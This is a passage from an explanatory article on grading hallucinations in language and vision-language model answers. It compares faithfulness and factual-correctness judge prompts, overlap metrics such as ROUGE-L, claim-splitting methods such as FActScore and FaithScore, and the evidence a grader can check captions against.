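To see how much this matters in practice, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from the datasets TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open-weight models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question, giving 900 answers.

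A human annotator then labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. The annotator first compared each answer with the reference, then looked up any specific claims the reference didn't settle. Answers could include true details that weren't in the reference, but one false detail made the whole answer a hallucination. By this standard, 38% of Gemma's answers, 45% of Llama's and 51% of Mistral's were hallucinations. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90% of them (kappa = 0.81).

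Seven language models judged the same answers under different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as "any claim that is not supported by, or contradicted by, the reference answer" and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. The factual-correctness prompt distinguished claims absent from the reference from claims the reference contradicts, and stated that correct additional details are not hallucinations. It also had the judge answer a short series of yes-or-no questions.

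The table shows the results on Mistral's 300 answers, of which the annotator marked 153 as hallucinated and 147 as sound. The numbers in brackets are false positives, then false negatives.

| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | Kappa, factual-correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.021 (144, 0) | 0.619 (40, 17) |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.194 (117, 2) | 0.626 (32, 24) |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.389 (72, 19) | 0.601 (23, 37) |
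| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.693 (28, 18) | 0.706 (24, 20) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.378 (60, 33) | 0.496 (15, 61) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.213 (89, 28) | 0.428 (34, 52) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.278 (65, 43) | 0.218 (2, 117) |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 answers. It caught every hallucination but also flagged 144 of the 147 sound answers, so its kappa was close to zero. A benchmark built on these labels would report a hallucination rate of 99%, whereas the annotator found 51%. A sample of human labels can help correct a biased rate, if one is available. Mistral's answers were the hardest set for GPT-5.4. With the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5.4's kappa rose to 0.779 on Llama's answers and 0.766 on Gemma's, not far below the agreement between the two annotators.

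Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed. Even with the faithfulness prompt, it flagged only 28 of Mistral's sound answers, so it must have accepted many true additions that the prompt's definition ruled out. GPT-5.4 followed the same definition almost exactly. Claude agrees better with the annotator here because the annotator was labelling factual correctness. For a benchmark meant to measure strict faithfulness, GPT-5.4 might be the better judge. We can't tell from this study, because it has no human labels for faithfulness, and its "false positives" are errors only by the standard of factual correctness.

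The factual-correctness prompt raised kappa in 19 of the 21 combinations of judge and answering model. In both exceptions the judge was Llama-3-8B, grading Mistral's answers in one and its own in the other. On Mistral's answers, it went from flagging too much to flagging too little, and missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations. Like all the other judges, it had passed a test of the rule on six simple cases. Valjakka and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble applying the rule to realistic answers. Another likely reason is that the factual-correctness prompt requires more knowledge. Flagging "the capital of Queensland" as a false description of Melbourne requires some knowledge of Australian geography, whereas the faithfulness prompt only requires the judge to check whether the reference mentions Queensland.

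These results come from three small models answering English questions with short references. Larger models may add false details less often, in which case a larger share of a strict judge's flags would be wrong, but the study didn't test that. One person assigned the main labels, with no second annotator to settle doubtful cases.

### Was it the criterion or the prompt?

The two prompts define a hallucination differently, but the factual-correctness prompt is also longer and more structured, which alone might have made the judges more careful. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote two more prompts, one with the faithfulness criterion in the structured format and one with the factual-correctness criterion in a short format. GPT-5-mini judged all 900 answers with each of the four prompts.

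| Criterion | Format | Kappa | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | short | 0.409 | 266 | 13 |
| Faithfulness | structured | 0.305 | 317 | 15 |
| Factual correctness | short | 0.714 | 60 | 67 |
| Factual correctness | structured | 0.739 | 56 | 60 |

Changing the criterion made a large difference in either format. Adding structure without changing the criterion made the faithfulness judge worse, presumably because the judge applied the strict rule more consistently. It hardly affected the factual-correctness judge. An even longer prompt, with extra instructions for unusual references such as "unknown", didn't consistently help either. Most of the benefit seems to come from a sentence or two on what to do about missing information.

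A second experiment tested whether the additions caused the false positives. It used the 140 answers that both annotators had marked as sound. A language model reduced each answer to its core only by deleting words. People checked the results and threw out two failed cuts. The remaining 138 answers shrank from an average of 48 words to 16.

GPT-5-mini, using the faithfulness prompt, flagged 52.9% of the full answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones. Forty-five answers went from flagged to passed, and only four went from passed to flagged. One of the 45 was a reply about the River Yarra, which said that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria.

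This is good evidence that true additions cause many of the false positives, though not all of them, since nearly a quarter of the bare answers still failed. Deleting the additions also shortens the answers, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. Even with the better prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (the word pieces that models process), but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Disagreement was slightly higher still on answers cut off mid-sentence by the length limit. Descriptions of pictures are often long, so judges will probably agree with annotators less often on them than on one-line answers.

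### Word overlap and strict entailment as labels

Many researchers label hallucinations without a judge. They need the labels to test hallucination detectors, which try to spot hallucinations without seeing the reference, for example from the model's uncertainty about its own words. To get the labels, they commonly compute ROUGE-L between the answer and the reference and call the answer hallucinated if the score falls below a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5. This applies the faithfulness criterion crudely, because every added word lowers the score whether or not it is true.

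Valjakka and colleagues tested ROUGE-L and BERTScore, which compares word embeddings, against their human labels. They picked each threshold on two thirds of the answers and applied it to the rest. They also tried an 11-billion-parameter entailment model, using the reference as the premise and flagging any answer whose probability of following from it was below 0.5. Each cell gives kappa, then false positives and false negatives.

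| Label source | Llama-3-8B's answers | Gemma-2-9B's answers | Mistral-7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.353 (25, 68) | 0.473 (26, 46) | 0.385 (12, 81) |
| BERTScore | 0.318 (50, 51) | 0.486 (56, 21) | 0.394 (40, 51) |
| Strict entailment | 0.053 (155, 1) | 0.025 (175, 3) | 0.049 (138, 2) |

Strict entailment did little better than chance. It flagged 175 of Gemma's 186 sound answers, because a reference can be too short to entail a correct answer. Read literally, the reference "Melbourne" doesn't entail "The River Yarra flows through Melbourne", since it doesn't mention a river. Lowering the threshold to 0.01, the best setting in hindsight, raised kappa to between 0.217 and 0.395.

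ROUGE-L's errors, by contrast, were mostly missed hallucinations. Because the measure penalizes additions, its thresholds had been tuned down to between 0.03 and 0.07 to avoid flagging long correct answers. At that level, almost any word shared with the reference is enough for an answer to pass.

The example of the woman in the red apron shows why no threshold works well. For the five answers scored earlier against "slicing bread", ROUGE-L gives the same values as F1. At a threshold of 0.3, "she is not slicing bread" (0.57) and "slicing cake" (0.50) pass, while the answer with the knife and the dog (0.27) fails. At 0.05, that answer also passes, along with its claim about the dog, and the correct answer "cutting a loaf" is the only one that still fails.

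The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) already cited evidence that overlap metrics correlate poorly with human judgments of hallucination. Two papers from EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference, showed how this affects research that depends on those metrics.

In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), three people graded 200 answers from Mistral-7B, chosen to include cases where ROUGE-L and a judge disagreed. With the usual threshold of 0.3, ROUGE-L caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong, but only 40% of the answers it flagged were wrong. GPT-4o-mini as a judge also caught 96%, and 74% of its flags were right. The selection makes ROUGE-L look worse than it would on ordinary answers, but the judge was still clearly more precise. ROUGE-L's most common error was to flag a long correct answer, such as a full sentence about Jane Austen and *Pride and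 Prejudice* where the reference was just "1813".

The researchers then re-tested existing detectors using the judge's labels instead of ROUGE-L's. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random sound one, so guessing scores 0.5. On one question set, a detector based on perplexity (how unlikely the model found its own words) fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, which is calculated relative to the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is about 31%, which is still large.

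A "detector" that only measured answer length scored 0.934 against the ROUGE-L labels on that set, higher than all six established methods, but 0.634 against the judge's labels. The ROUGE-L labels largely reflected answer length, so methods that were sensitive to length scored well against them.

In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of hallucination metric with human labels for conversations and questions based on a supplied text. Most metrics agreed only weakly with one another and did well on some datasets but badly on others. A classifier trained on dialogue scored 0.83 on one set of conversations and 0.49 on another, where guessing would score about 0.5. GPT-4 as a judge was the most dependable, averaging 0.74.

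Kulkarni and colleagues found that two of the metrics had labelled every response in a pair of datasets as a hallucination. The metrics seemed to do well because hallucinations were so common in those datasets that this label was usually right. Calculating kappa would have revealed the problem, since it corrects for chance agreement.

Newer benchmarks still have this problem. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) used a simple measure of text similarity to get near-perfect detection scores on widely used benchmarks by exploiting quirks in their construction. When they controlled for these quirks, most established detectors did little better than chance.

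### Partly false answers and refusals

Even designers who choose the same criterion can disagree about how to apply it. One question is whether a single false detail should sink an otherwise correct answer. For Valjakka and colleagues it does, so "Melbourne, the capital of Queensland" is a hallucination. The annotators for *HalluScore* (2026) label such an answer "no hallucination" and mark the false words separately as a partial hallucination. Both rules are defensible, but they can produce very different rates from the same answers, especially long ones. (*HalluScore* also uses "faithfulness hallucination" for an answer that misreads the question, which has nothing to do with support from a text.)

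Refusals are also hard to classify. "I am not sure" passes both criteria above, and *HalluScore* also treats cautious answers as free of hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations, which makes its labels closer to plain incorrectness. Kim and colleagues want to separate any answer that openly expresses uncertainty from hallucinations, because the reader has been warned. They surveyed 24 authors of hallucination papers. Of these, 23 agreed that the two should be distinguished, but only four had done so in their own work.

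A grader that reports correctness separately can be lenient here. The refusal already gets no credit for correctness, so the grader doesn't need to penalize it again by counting it as a fabricated claim.

### When strict faithfulness is the right target

Strict faithfulness is still usually the right criterion when people want to know what a particular text says. For this reason, Valjakka and colleagues do not apply their criticism to summarization or to answering from retrieved documents. If a model summarizes a contract and adds a true fact about contract law, the reader may mistake that fact for one of the contract's terms. In the conversations that Kulkarni and colleagues studied, a response counted as faithful only if the supplied text supported it, so a true remark from the model's memory would fail.

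How often a strict rule penalizes true claims depends on how many unsupported additions are true. In the news summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied, true additions were rare, so a strict grader would seldom have flagged one. For Mistral's answers to general-knowledge questions, almost half of the answers that GPT-5.4 flagged under the strict prompt were sound. These are different tasks and old models, but a designer can check how many of a few dozen flagged answers are sound before choosing a rule.

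### Applying the choice to captions

Unlike Valjakka and colleagues' judges, a grader with a caption can change the evidence set, meaning everything it may use to check a claim. A reference answer gives the right answer to the question, but it isn't meant to list everything a model may truthfully say about the picture. The caption comes much closer to doing that, so the grader should check faithfulness against the caption and correctness against the reference.

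For the photograph of the woman slicing bread, the choice of evidence matters as much as the choice of criterion.

| Answer | Must follow from the reference | Must follow from the caption | Must not be contradicted or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| "slicing bread" | sound | sound | sound |
| "slicing bread while a cat watches" | hallucinated | sound | sound |
| "slicing bread with a serrated knife" | hallucinated | hallucinated | depends on the photograph |
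| "slicing bread while a dog watches from the chair" | hallucinated | hallucinated | hallucinated |

Checking claims against the caption instead of the reference means that the cat counts as supported and the dog still doesn't. The reference should also stay in the evidence set, since it may contain something that the caption leaves out. Otherwise, if the question were about the brand on the bread bag and the caption didn't mention a bag, a correct answer would count as unfaithful.

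The serrated knife is harder to check, and the lesson from general-knowledge questions only partly applies. A judge may have learned in training that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria, but it can't have learned which knife was in this photograph. If a designer copies the factual-correctness prompt and gives the judge only a caption, the judge can look for contradictions but usually can't verify details the caption omits, so an invented knife will pass as easily as a real one. For claims about what is in the picture, the factual-correctness criterion becomes "not contradicted by the caption", which is weaker than what Valjakka and colleagues tested.

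Showing the grader the image helps with the knife, but the designer still has to decide how to treat claims that the image doesn't settle. Under the strict annotation guidelines in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), calling a generic tropical beach "a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination, even though the guess could be right. The guidelines do allow a street to be called Parisian if the Eiffel Tower is in the background, because that is a reasonable inference from the picture.

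A grading prompt in *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) is more lenient. The judge first lists the differences between a model's caption and a reference caption, sorting them into contradictions, extra information and missing facts. It then checks the model's version of each against the image. The judge doesn't count extra information as a hallucination if the image confirms it, or a contradiction as one if the image shows that the model was right and the reference wrong. A claim also passes if the judge can't tell from the image whether it is true, so the claim about the beach in Thailand might well pass.

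When only a caption is available, it is safest to delay deciding whether claims absent from it count as unsupported. If the judge records whether each claim is supported, contradicted or absent, the designer can compute both a strict rate that counts contradicted and absent claims and a lenient rate that counts only contradicted ones. A wide gap between the two means that the result depends mostly on how the grader treats missing details. If the judge instead gives the whole answer a single verdict of "hallucinated", the designer can't compute these rates without grading everything again.

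## Splitting an answer into claims and checking each one

Before a grader can record whether each claim is supported, contradicted or absent, it needs a list of claims. Suppose a model gives a wordier version of the second bread-slicing answer: "She is slicing bread with a serrated knife, probably for sandwiches, while a dog watches from the cosy chair. Let me know if you'd like more detail!" The grader works through these steps:

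1. Keep the sentences that describe the picture. The offer of more detail drops out.
2. Split them into single claims: she is slicing bread, her knife is serrated, the bread is for sandwiches, a dog is watching from the chair, and the chair is cosy.
3. Replace pronouns, so that "she" becomes "the woman" and each claim makes sense on its own.
4. Set aside opinions, such as the cosy chair, and hedged guesses, such as the sandwiches.
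5. Compare each remaining claim with the evidence.
6. Record the relation and the passage behind it. "Slices bread" supports the first claim, "a cat watches from a chair" contradicts the claim about the dog, and no passage settles whether the knife is serrated.
7. Combine the verdicts into a score for the whole answer.

The splitting prompt in *IntroConformal* (2026) leaves out evaluative claims such as "a serene backdrop", but it restates hedged claims as plain assertions instead of setting them aside. For example, "Probably for sandwiches" becomes "the bread is for sandwiches", which is graded as if the model had asserted it. This penalizes a model for a guess that it openly marked as one, but if hedged claims are set aside, a model can avoid penalties by putting "probably" in front of anything. If a grader keeps hedged claims on a separate list, they can be counted either way later.

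### From biographies to pictures

The procedure became widespread after Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used it to score biographies. They asked three systems of the time for biographies of 183 people. Freelancers split each biography into atomic facts, which are short sentences with one piece of information each, and checked the facts against Wikipedia. The score for a biography y is a simple share:

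FActScore(y) = (facts in y that the source supports) / (all facts in y)

ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 facts on average and scored 58%. Min and colleagues rejected all-or-nothing verdicts because a text with two thirds of its facts right would get the same zero as one with a tenth right. Judging whole sentences didn't solve the problem, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

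The score is based on the assumptions that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions. Descriptions checked against captions fit the first two less well, because people can disagree about whether "slicing" implies a knife, and an invented dog is a more serious error than a slightly wrong shade of red. The score also doesn't account for what an answer leaves out. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source continuation, uses the same steps and assumptions.

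*FAITHSCORE* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to answers about images, which often mix description with commentary. When asked what is unusual about a photo, a model may reply that a man is ironing clothes on the back of a car, and add that people usually iron indoors. The photo can support the first statement but not the second, which is common knowledge. FaithScore therefore splits the answer at punctuation marks, has ChatGPT label each piece as descriptive or analytical, and checks only the descriptive pieces.

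Nearly half of the pieces in the annotated answers were analytical rather than descriptive, so a grader that checked them all would probably flag a lot of harmless commentary. ChatGPT's labels matched people's 91% of the time. But excluding analytical pieces can also leave errors unchecked. In one example, "The image features a white bird" is descriptive and "which is likely a swan" is analytical, so a wrong guess about the species would not lower the model's score.

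ChatGPT next splits the descriptive pieces into claims about objects, relations, colours, counts and anything else, and a vision model decides whether the image supports each one. Jing, Li and colleagues found that the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings, while ROUGE-L's correlation was slightly negative. The correlation rose to 0.58 when the vision model checked claims that people had corrected, so part of the error came from the steps before the vision model's check.

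*OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same steps to captions of video and audio as well as images. GPT-4.1 splits each caption into claims, on average 4.2 for an image, 5.6 for a video and 3.5 for an audio recording. Other models check the claims, and GPT-5.2 makes the final judgment from their findings. The system's score (the average of its F1 on hallucinated claims and its F1 on non-hallucinated ones) was 83 for image captions, 77 for video and 74 for audio.

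*A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) uses claim checking to repair captions rather than grade them. A vision model answers "True or False?" for each claim, and a language model then rewrites the caption without the claims that failed. PROVE applies the same idea in a more rigid format, using graphs of small facts.

### Comparing a claim with the evidence

The cheapest checker is an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. Its training data are pairs of sentences like the ones Bowman and colleagues collected. The grader supplies the caption as the premise and the claim as the second text, and gets back a probability. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, turns these probabilities into a hallucination score for an answer with N claims:

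score = 1 − (P(c₁) + P(c₂) + … + P(c_N)) / N

P(c) is the probability that the most relevant passage entails claim c. The average loses some information, because two claims at 0.5 give the same score as one at 1 and one at 0.

A language model can do the same job by giving one verdict per claim. Cherif scores the answer as 1 minus the share of claims this judge marks as supported. The judge gave nearly every answer the same score, but the study used only small models, so it is weak evidence about strong judges.

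A judge can also score the whole answer on a scale without splitting it into claims. In 2024, Jing and colleagues at the travel company (a different Jing from FaithScore's) compared this approach with HHEM, an entailment model with 184 million parameters. Their rubric ran from 1 (highly unfaithful) to 5 (highly faithful) and covered whether the facts traced back to the source, whether the adjectives had equivalents there, whether the answer added outside knowledge, and whether the tone matched. They rescaled HHEM's output to the same range.

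In one test, researchers gradually replaced the sentences in 51 five-sentence summaries of customer-support conversations with versions in which GPT-4o had either changed or added a fact.

| Checker | No sentence altered | Changed fact in every sentence | Added fact in every sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.90 | 1.06 | 1.29 |
| GPT-4, giving no reasons | 4.84 | 1.57 | 2.16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.92 | 1.12 | 1.27 |
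| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.00 | 4.65 | 4.35 |
| HHEM | 4.25 | 1.55 | 3.27 |
| HHEM, tuned on added facts | 4.16 | 1.15 | 1.08 |

The two best judges did well, and both did better than the standard entailment model. HHEM handled additions poorly, giving 3.27 out of 5 to summaries in which every sentence contained something that wasn't in the source. Extra training on examples of additions fixed this, but too much of it made the model overly strict with creative wording.

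GPT-4 also lowered its mark less for additions at first. With one sentence in five altered, the mark fell to 3.23 for a changed fact but only to 4.13 for an added one. This was partly because the rubric allowed some unverifiable information at a mark of 3. Additions are probably also harder to notice. A changed price conflicts with a particular number in the source, but to identify an addition the checker has to search the whole source and find no support for it.

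GPT-4 took nearly seven seconds per summary when it gave reasons, while HHEM took less than a hundredth of a second. Later models have replaced all of these, so the ranking is out of date. The test also used errors that a single model was asked to generate, which may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

### Recording the passage or the place

Recording the passage behind each verdict lets someone else check the verdict. A verdict can be right even when the cited passage doesn't support it. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) uses an entailment model to measure the share of "supported" verdicts in fact-checking whose cited passage entails the claim. On one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B gave the right verdict 67% of the time, but only 30% of its "supported" verdicts cited a passage that entailed the claim.

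Often the passage a judge cites is on the right topic but gives a different date, quantity or event from the claim. In the bread example, a judge might cite "a cat watches from a chair" as support for a claim that the cat is asleep there. If the judge records the passage, a second checker can catch the mistake by reading only that passage.

When the evidence is an image, a region of the picture takes the place of a passage. *GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026) tests whether models can find that region. A model receives an image and a one-sentence caption, which usually contains an error, and has to explain any error and draw a box around the part of the image that shows it. The captions average 25 words. The test set has 5,606 sentences on 2,569 images, and its mismatched pairs came from six image-to-text models and two image generators. People wrote the reference explanations and drew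 the boxes, and reviewers corrected them.

GPT-5 scored the explanations from 0 to 5, and Gao and colleagues rescaled the scores to be out of 100. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the human box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

| Model | Explanation, all captions | Explanation, sound captions only | Correct boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70 | 58 | 17.4% |
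| GPT-5 mini | 70 | 68 | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 62 | 64 | 22.8% |
| InternVL-3.5 8B | 44 | 82 | 10.3% |

The models were much better at explaining an error than at locating it. GPT-5 also graded its own answers, so its score of 70 may be too high. It scored lowest on captions with no errors, which suggests that it sometimes reported errors that weren't there. InternVL's 8B model, the weakest overall, did best on those captions, perhaps because it rarely reported any errors.

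Models seem able to learn to locate errors. Training on about 35,000 annotated sentences raised one model's share of correct boxes from 12% to 30%, though its explanations improved by only four points. For now, a grader that has both a caption and an image can rely more on a passage quoted from the caption than on a box drawn on the image.

### Combining the verdicts

After checking every claim, the grader can report the share of claims that are supported, as FActScore does, or flag the answer if any claim fails. Yang and colleagues define an answer as hallucinated if it contains even one unsupported or contradicted claim.

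The original second answer is "slicing bread with a serrated knife while a dog watches from the chair". The caption supports only one of its three claims, the slicing, so the answer scores 33%. The other rule labels the whole answer hallucinated.

The 33% depends on how finely the grader splits the answer. FaithScore lists the existence of each object as a separate claim. In its ironing example, an answer that puts the man on the front of the car instead of the back still scores 80%, because the man, the clothes, the car and the ironing are all correct. Splitting the bread answer this way gives seven claims: there is bread, there is a knife, there is a dog, there is a chair, the woman is slicing bread, the knife is serrated, and the dog is watching from the chair. If the grader accepts that slicing implies a knife, four of the seven are supported and the score rises to 57%, but the flag stays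 the same. Because splitting alone can change the share of supported claims, shares are comparable only between answers processed by the same splitter.

The flag has a different problem, which is length. If the checker wrongly flags each sound claim with probability p, independently of the others, it flags a sound answer of n claims with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Claims in a sound answer | Chance of a wrong flag if p = 5% | Expected share supported |
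|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 14% | 95% |
| 10 | 40% | 95% |
| 35 | 83% | 95% |

A checker that correctly passes 95% of sound claims would therefore flag about 40% of sound ten-claim answers. It would flag most error-free biographies of the length that ChatGPT wrote for Min and colleagues. To keep the rate at 5% for ten claims, it could wrongly flag only about one sound claim in 200. A checker's mistakes are not fully independent, because misreading one phrase in the caption may lead it to wrongly flag several claims at once. This concentrates the mistakes in fewer answers and makes the true rates somewhat lower than the table's. A model that writes longer answers will still look worse under this rule, even if it invents nothing.

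The choice of rule can also change which model looks better. Jing, Li and colleagues computed both the share of supported claims and the share of descriptive pieces without any hallucination, which amounts to flagging every piece that contains one. Among six models answering questions about 1,000 images, LLaVA ranked second by claims and fourth by pieces, while mPLUG-Owl ranked fourth by claims and second by pieces. Counting flagged sentences favors a model whose errors are crowded into a few sentences over one that spreads them out.

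The share of claims that are wrong is useful for comparing models, as long as the same splitter processes all their answers. Flagging every answer that contains an error helps when a single error could mislead the reader, such as a blind person relying on a description of a photograph.

The grader can keep contradicted claims separate from absent ones when it combines verdicts. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026) describes a rule for doing this. A statement about an image is contradicted if any of its claims is contradicted, supported if all of them are supported, and undecided otherwise. Under this rule, the second bread answer is contradicted because of the dog. Without the dog, it would be undecided because of the knife.

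### How splitting goes wrong

The splitter can cut claims so finely that they lose their meaning. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, give the example of a sentence that puts France's population in 2026 at 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. One splitting method produces the bare claim that France has a population of 64.5 million, which a checker may reject because it omits the exclusion. Another method keeps the sentence whole, so a wrong year would make the entire claim fail even if the population figure were right. Liu and colleagues attach the year and the exclusion to the main claim as separate qualifiers, each of which can pass or fail. On 157 biographies, this brought scores modestly closer to human ones, with an average difference of 0.082, compared with 0.085 for bare claims and 0.090 for whole ones.

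Fine splitting can also hide errors. Suppose a model wrongly says that the cat in the bread photograph is wearing a red apron. If the splitter produces only "there is a cat" and "there is a red apron", the caption supports both claims and the checker misses the error.

Claims need their context even when the splitting is sensible. Vethiappan and colleagues found that judging each claim in isolation gave worse results than not splitting. Showing the model all the claims together, as parts of one statement, was about as accurate as showing it the unsplit statement (75.7% against 75.4%). Dey and Collomosse tried a rigid scheme that sorts a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how. With one model, accuracy on a standard fact-checking dataset fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. Checking the extracted passages again against the full claim raised it to 78.7%.

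The opposite fault is leaving a compound claim whole. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes checkers passing such claims on partial evidence. A judge that treats "slicing bread with a serrated knife" as one claim may find the bread in the caption and pass the claim without checking the slicing or the knife.

Missed claims are worse, because the grader can't flag a claim that isn't on the list. Yang and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's claims with human lists and measured coverage of 0.96 for images, 0.92 for video and 0.89 for audio. *DecMetrics* (2025) suggests testing for omissions automatically by recombining the claims and using an entailment model to estimate whether they entail the original text.

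Invented claims seem to be rarer. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) reports that 99% of the claims from its own splitter, Claimify, followed from the text. Claimify also identifies sentences that remain ambiguous in context, where other splitters might just pick one reading.

People and models don't always split a sentence into the same claims. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more for 48 of them. Many such differences are harmless. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a measure for long answers about veterinary medicine, reports that a manual check of 120 splits found problems in 11, mostly slight shifts in meaning and incomplete splits. Correcting them changed the average score by only 0.006.

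Other errors arise when the checker compares a claim with the caption. If the caption says only that a woman is slicing bread, a strict checker may flag "she is holding a knife" as invented, although slicing bread usually requires one. Entailment models may make this error less often. Jing and colleagues point out that the definition of entailment usually used to train these models accepts very probable inferences, not only certain ones.

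Checkers can also mistake a paraphrase for an addition. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B gave the lowest mark to a text partly because it had "plenty of onsite activities" where the source had "plenty to do right on site". GPT-4 made a related mistake when it gave the lowest mark to 6.8% of single sentences taken from good summaries, mainly because one sentence didn't cover everything in the source. A rubric written for whole answers can therefore unfairly penalize single claims, which aren't meant to be complete.

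Splitting an answer into claims doesn't always make the verdicts more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024) found no consistent gain from it, at two to four times the cost. Liu and colleagues found that checking short claims directly against supplied evidence beat every splitting method they tried, partly because a single rejected piece made the whole claim fail. But removing the splitting step from Yang and colleagues' system lowered its scores by between 6.6 and 7.9 points, a larger drop than from removing the vote among checkers.

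The results differ partly because Liu and colleagues needed one verdict on a short statement, while Yang and colleagues needed a verdict on every claim in a caption. In the experiments in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helped only when each claim came with its own matching evidence, and could hurt when every claim came with the same general evidence. The best claim size may also depend on the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that some checkers did not perform best on claims as small as FActScore's.

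A grader can usually judge a short answer like "slicing bread" as a whole, but it needs to split a long description into claims to report what share are correct or to show where the errors are. It is safer to give the grader the full answer alongside the list of claims and ask for a verdict and a quoted passage for each claim.

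## Grading when the caption leaves things out

A grader that checks every claim against a caption can still misjudge many of them, because no caption records everything in an image. The caption for the bread photograph, for example, doesn't give the cat's colour. If a model describes the cat as grey, a grader with only the caption can't tell whether the model took the colour from the photograph or made it up.

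### Judges that worked from labels and coordinates

Some early judges received even less information than a caption provides. In 2023 the public interface to GPT-4 accepted only text, so researchers had to describe each picture in words. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, introduced MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about photographs. They chose questions that an early model, LLaVA, answered with false claims. GPT-4 graded each response using the question, a human-written answer, and a list of the kinds of object in the picture.

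Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time about whether two models' responses contained hallucinations. GPT-4 flagged 84% of one model's responses and 61% of the other's, so a judge that flagged everything would have agreed with people fairly often. Still, if people flagged responses at similar rates, 94% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.85, which is high.

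Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, had less success with the same judge. When they compared two newer models, they disagreed with GPT-4's score in 21 of 96 cases. For a question about how many people were in a photograph, the reference answer was four, and the object names were "Girl, Human head, Human hair, Mammal, Dog, Person, Human face". A model answered that there were four people, "a man, a woman, and two children". GPT-4 flagged this valid answer as a hallucination, presumably because neither the reference answer nor the object names specified who the four people were.

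Incomplete captions also led GPT-4 to accept false claims. Another photograph shows the inside of a backpack on the left and the outside on the right. A model described a top view and a side view, and GPT-4 passed the response, although Amirloo and colleagues considered the side view a hallucination. In many other cases, they thought GPT-4 underrated an answer's helpfulness.

The two studies are hard to compare directly. Sun and colleagues' 94% covers only whether a response contained a hallucination, while Amirloo and colleagues looked at the whole score, which also reflects helpfulness. The newer models may also have made mistakes that were harder to spot from text.

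GAVIE, a grading method from *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023), gave its judge, GPT-4, dense captions, which describe many parts of a picture separately, and bounding boxes, the coordinates of rectangles drawn around objects. GPT-4 scored each answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy and again for relevance. With coordinates, a judge can work out that a cat is to the left of a woman, or count the chairs if each one has a box. It still can't tell whether a knife is serrated unless a caption mentions it.

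GAVIE's scores roughly matched experts' ratings on 40 examples, each with responses from four models. Scores that match only roughly can still include wrong penalties like the one for the four people, but the comparison doesn't show how often they occurred.

### Four sets of evidence

A grader can fill gaps in the caption with the reference answer, the source, or outside search results. Each addition removes some errors and introduces others.

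| Evidence | Errors it removes | Errors it brings in |
|---|---|---|
| Caption alone | Passing claims that conflict with the caption | Flagging true details that the caption omits, sometimes including the correct answer |
| Caption and reference answer | Flagging a correct answer because the caption omits it | Repeating any mistake in the reference answer |
| Caption and source | Flagging visible details that the caption omits, and passing false ones | Misreading the image, sound or video |
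| Caption and outside search | Flagging true background facts | Passing claims that are true in general but false of this source |

### Why the reference answer belongs in the evidence

The reference answer is the easiest thing to add to the caption, since the grader already has it for judging correctness. It often states a fact that the caption leaves out, like the brand on the bread bag, because benchmark makers like to ask about details. One MMHal-Bench question asks for the colour of a fire hydrant's cap, which a list of object names wouldn't include.

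Reference answers can also record what is not in a picture, which captions rarely do. Another MMHal-Bench question asks whether the jam on a slice of bread is strawberry, and the reference answer is that there is no jam. A grader with only the caption would probably classify a claim that the jam is strawberry as absent from the evidence and, if lenient, pass it. With the reference answer, the grader can mark the claim as contradicted.

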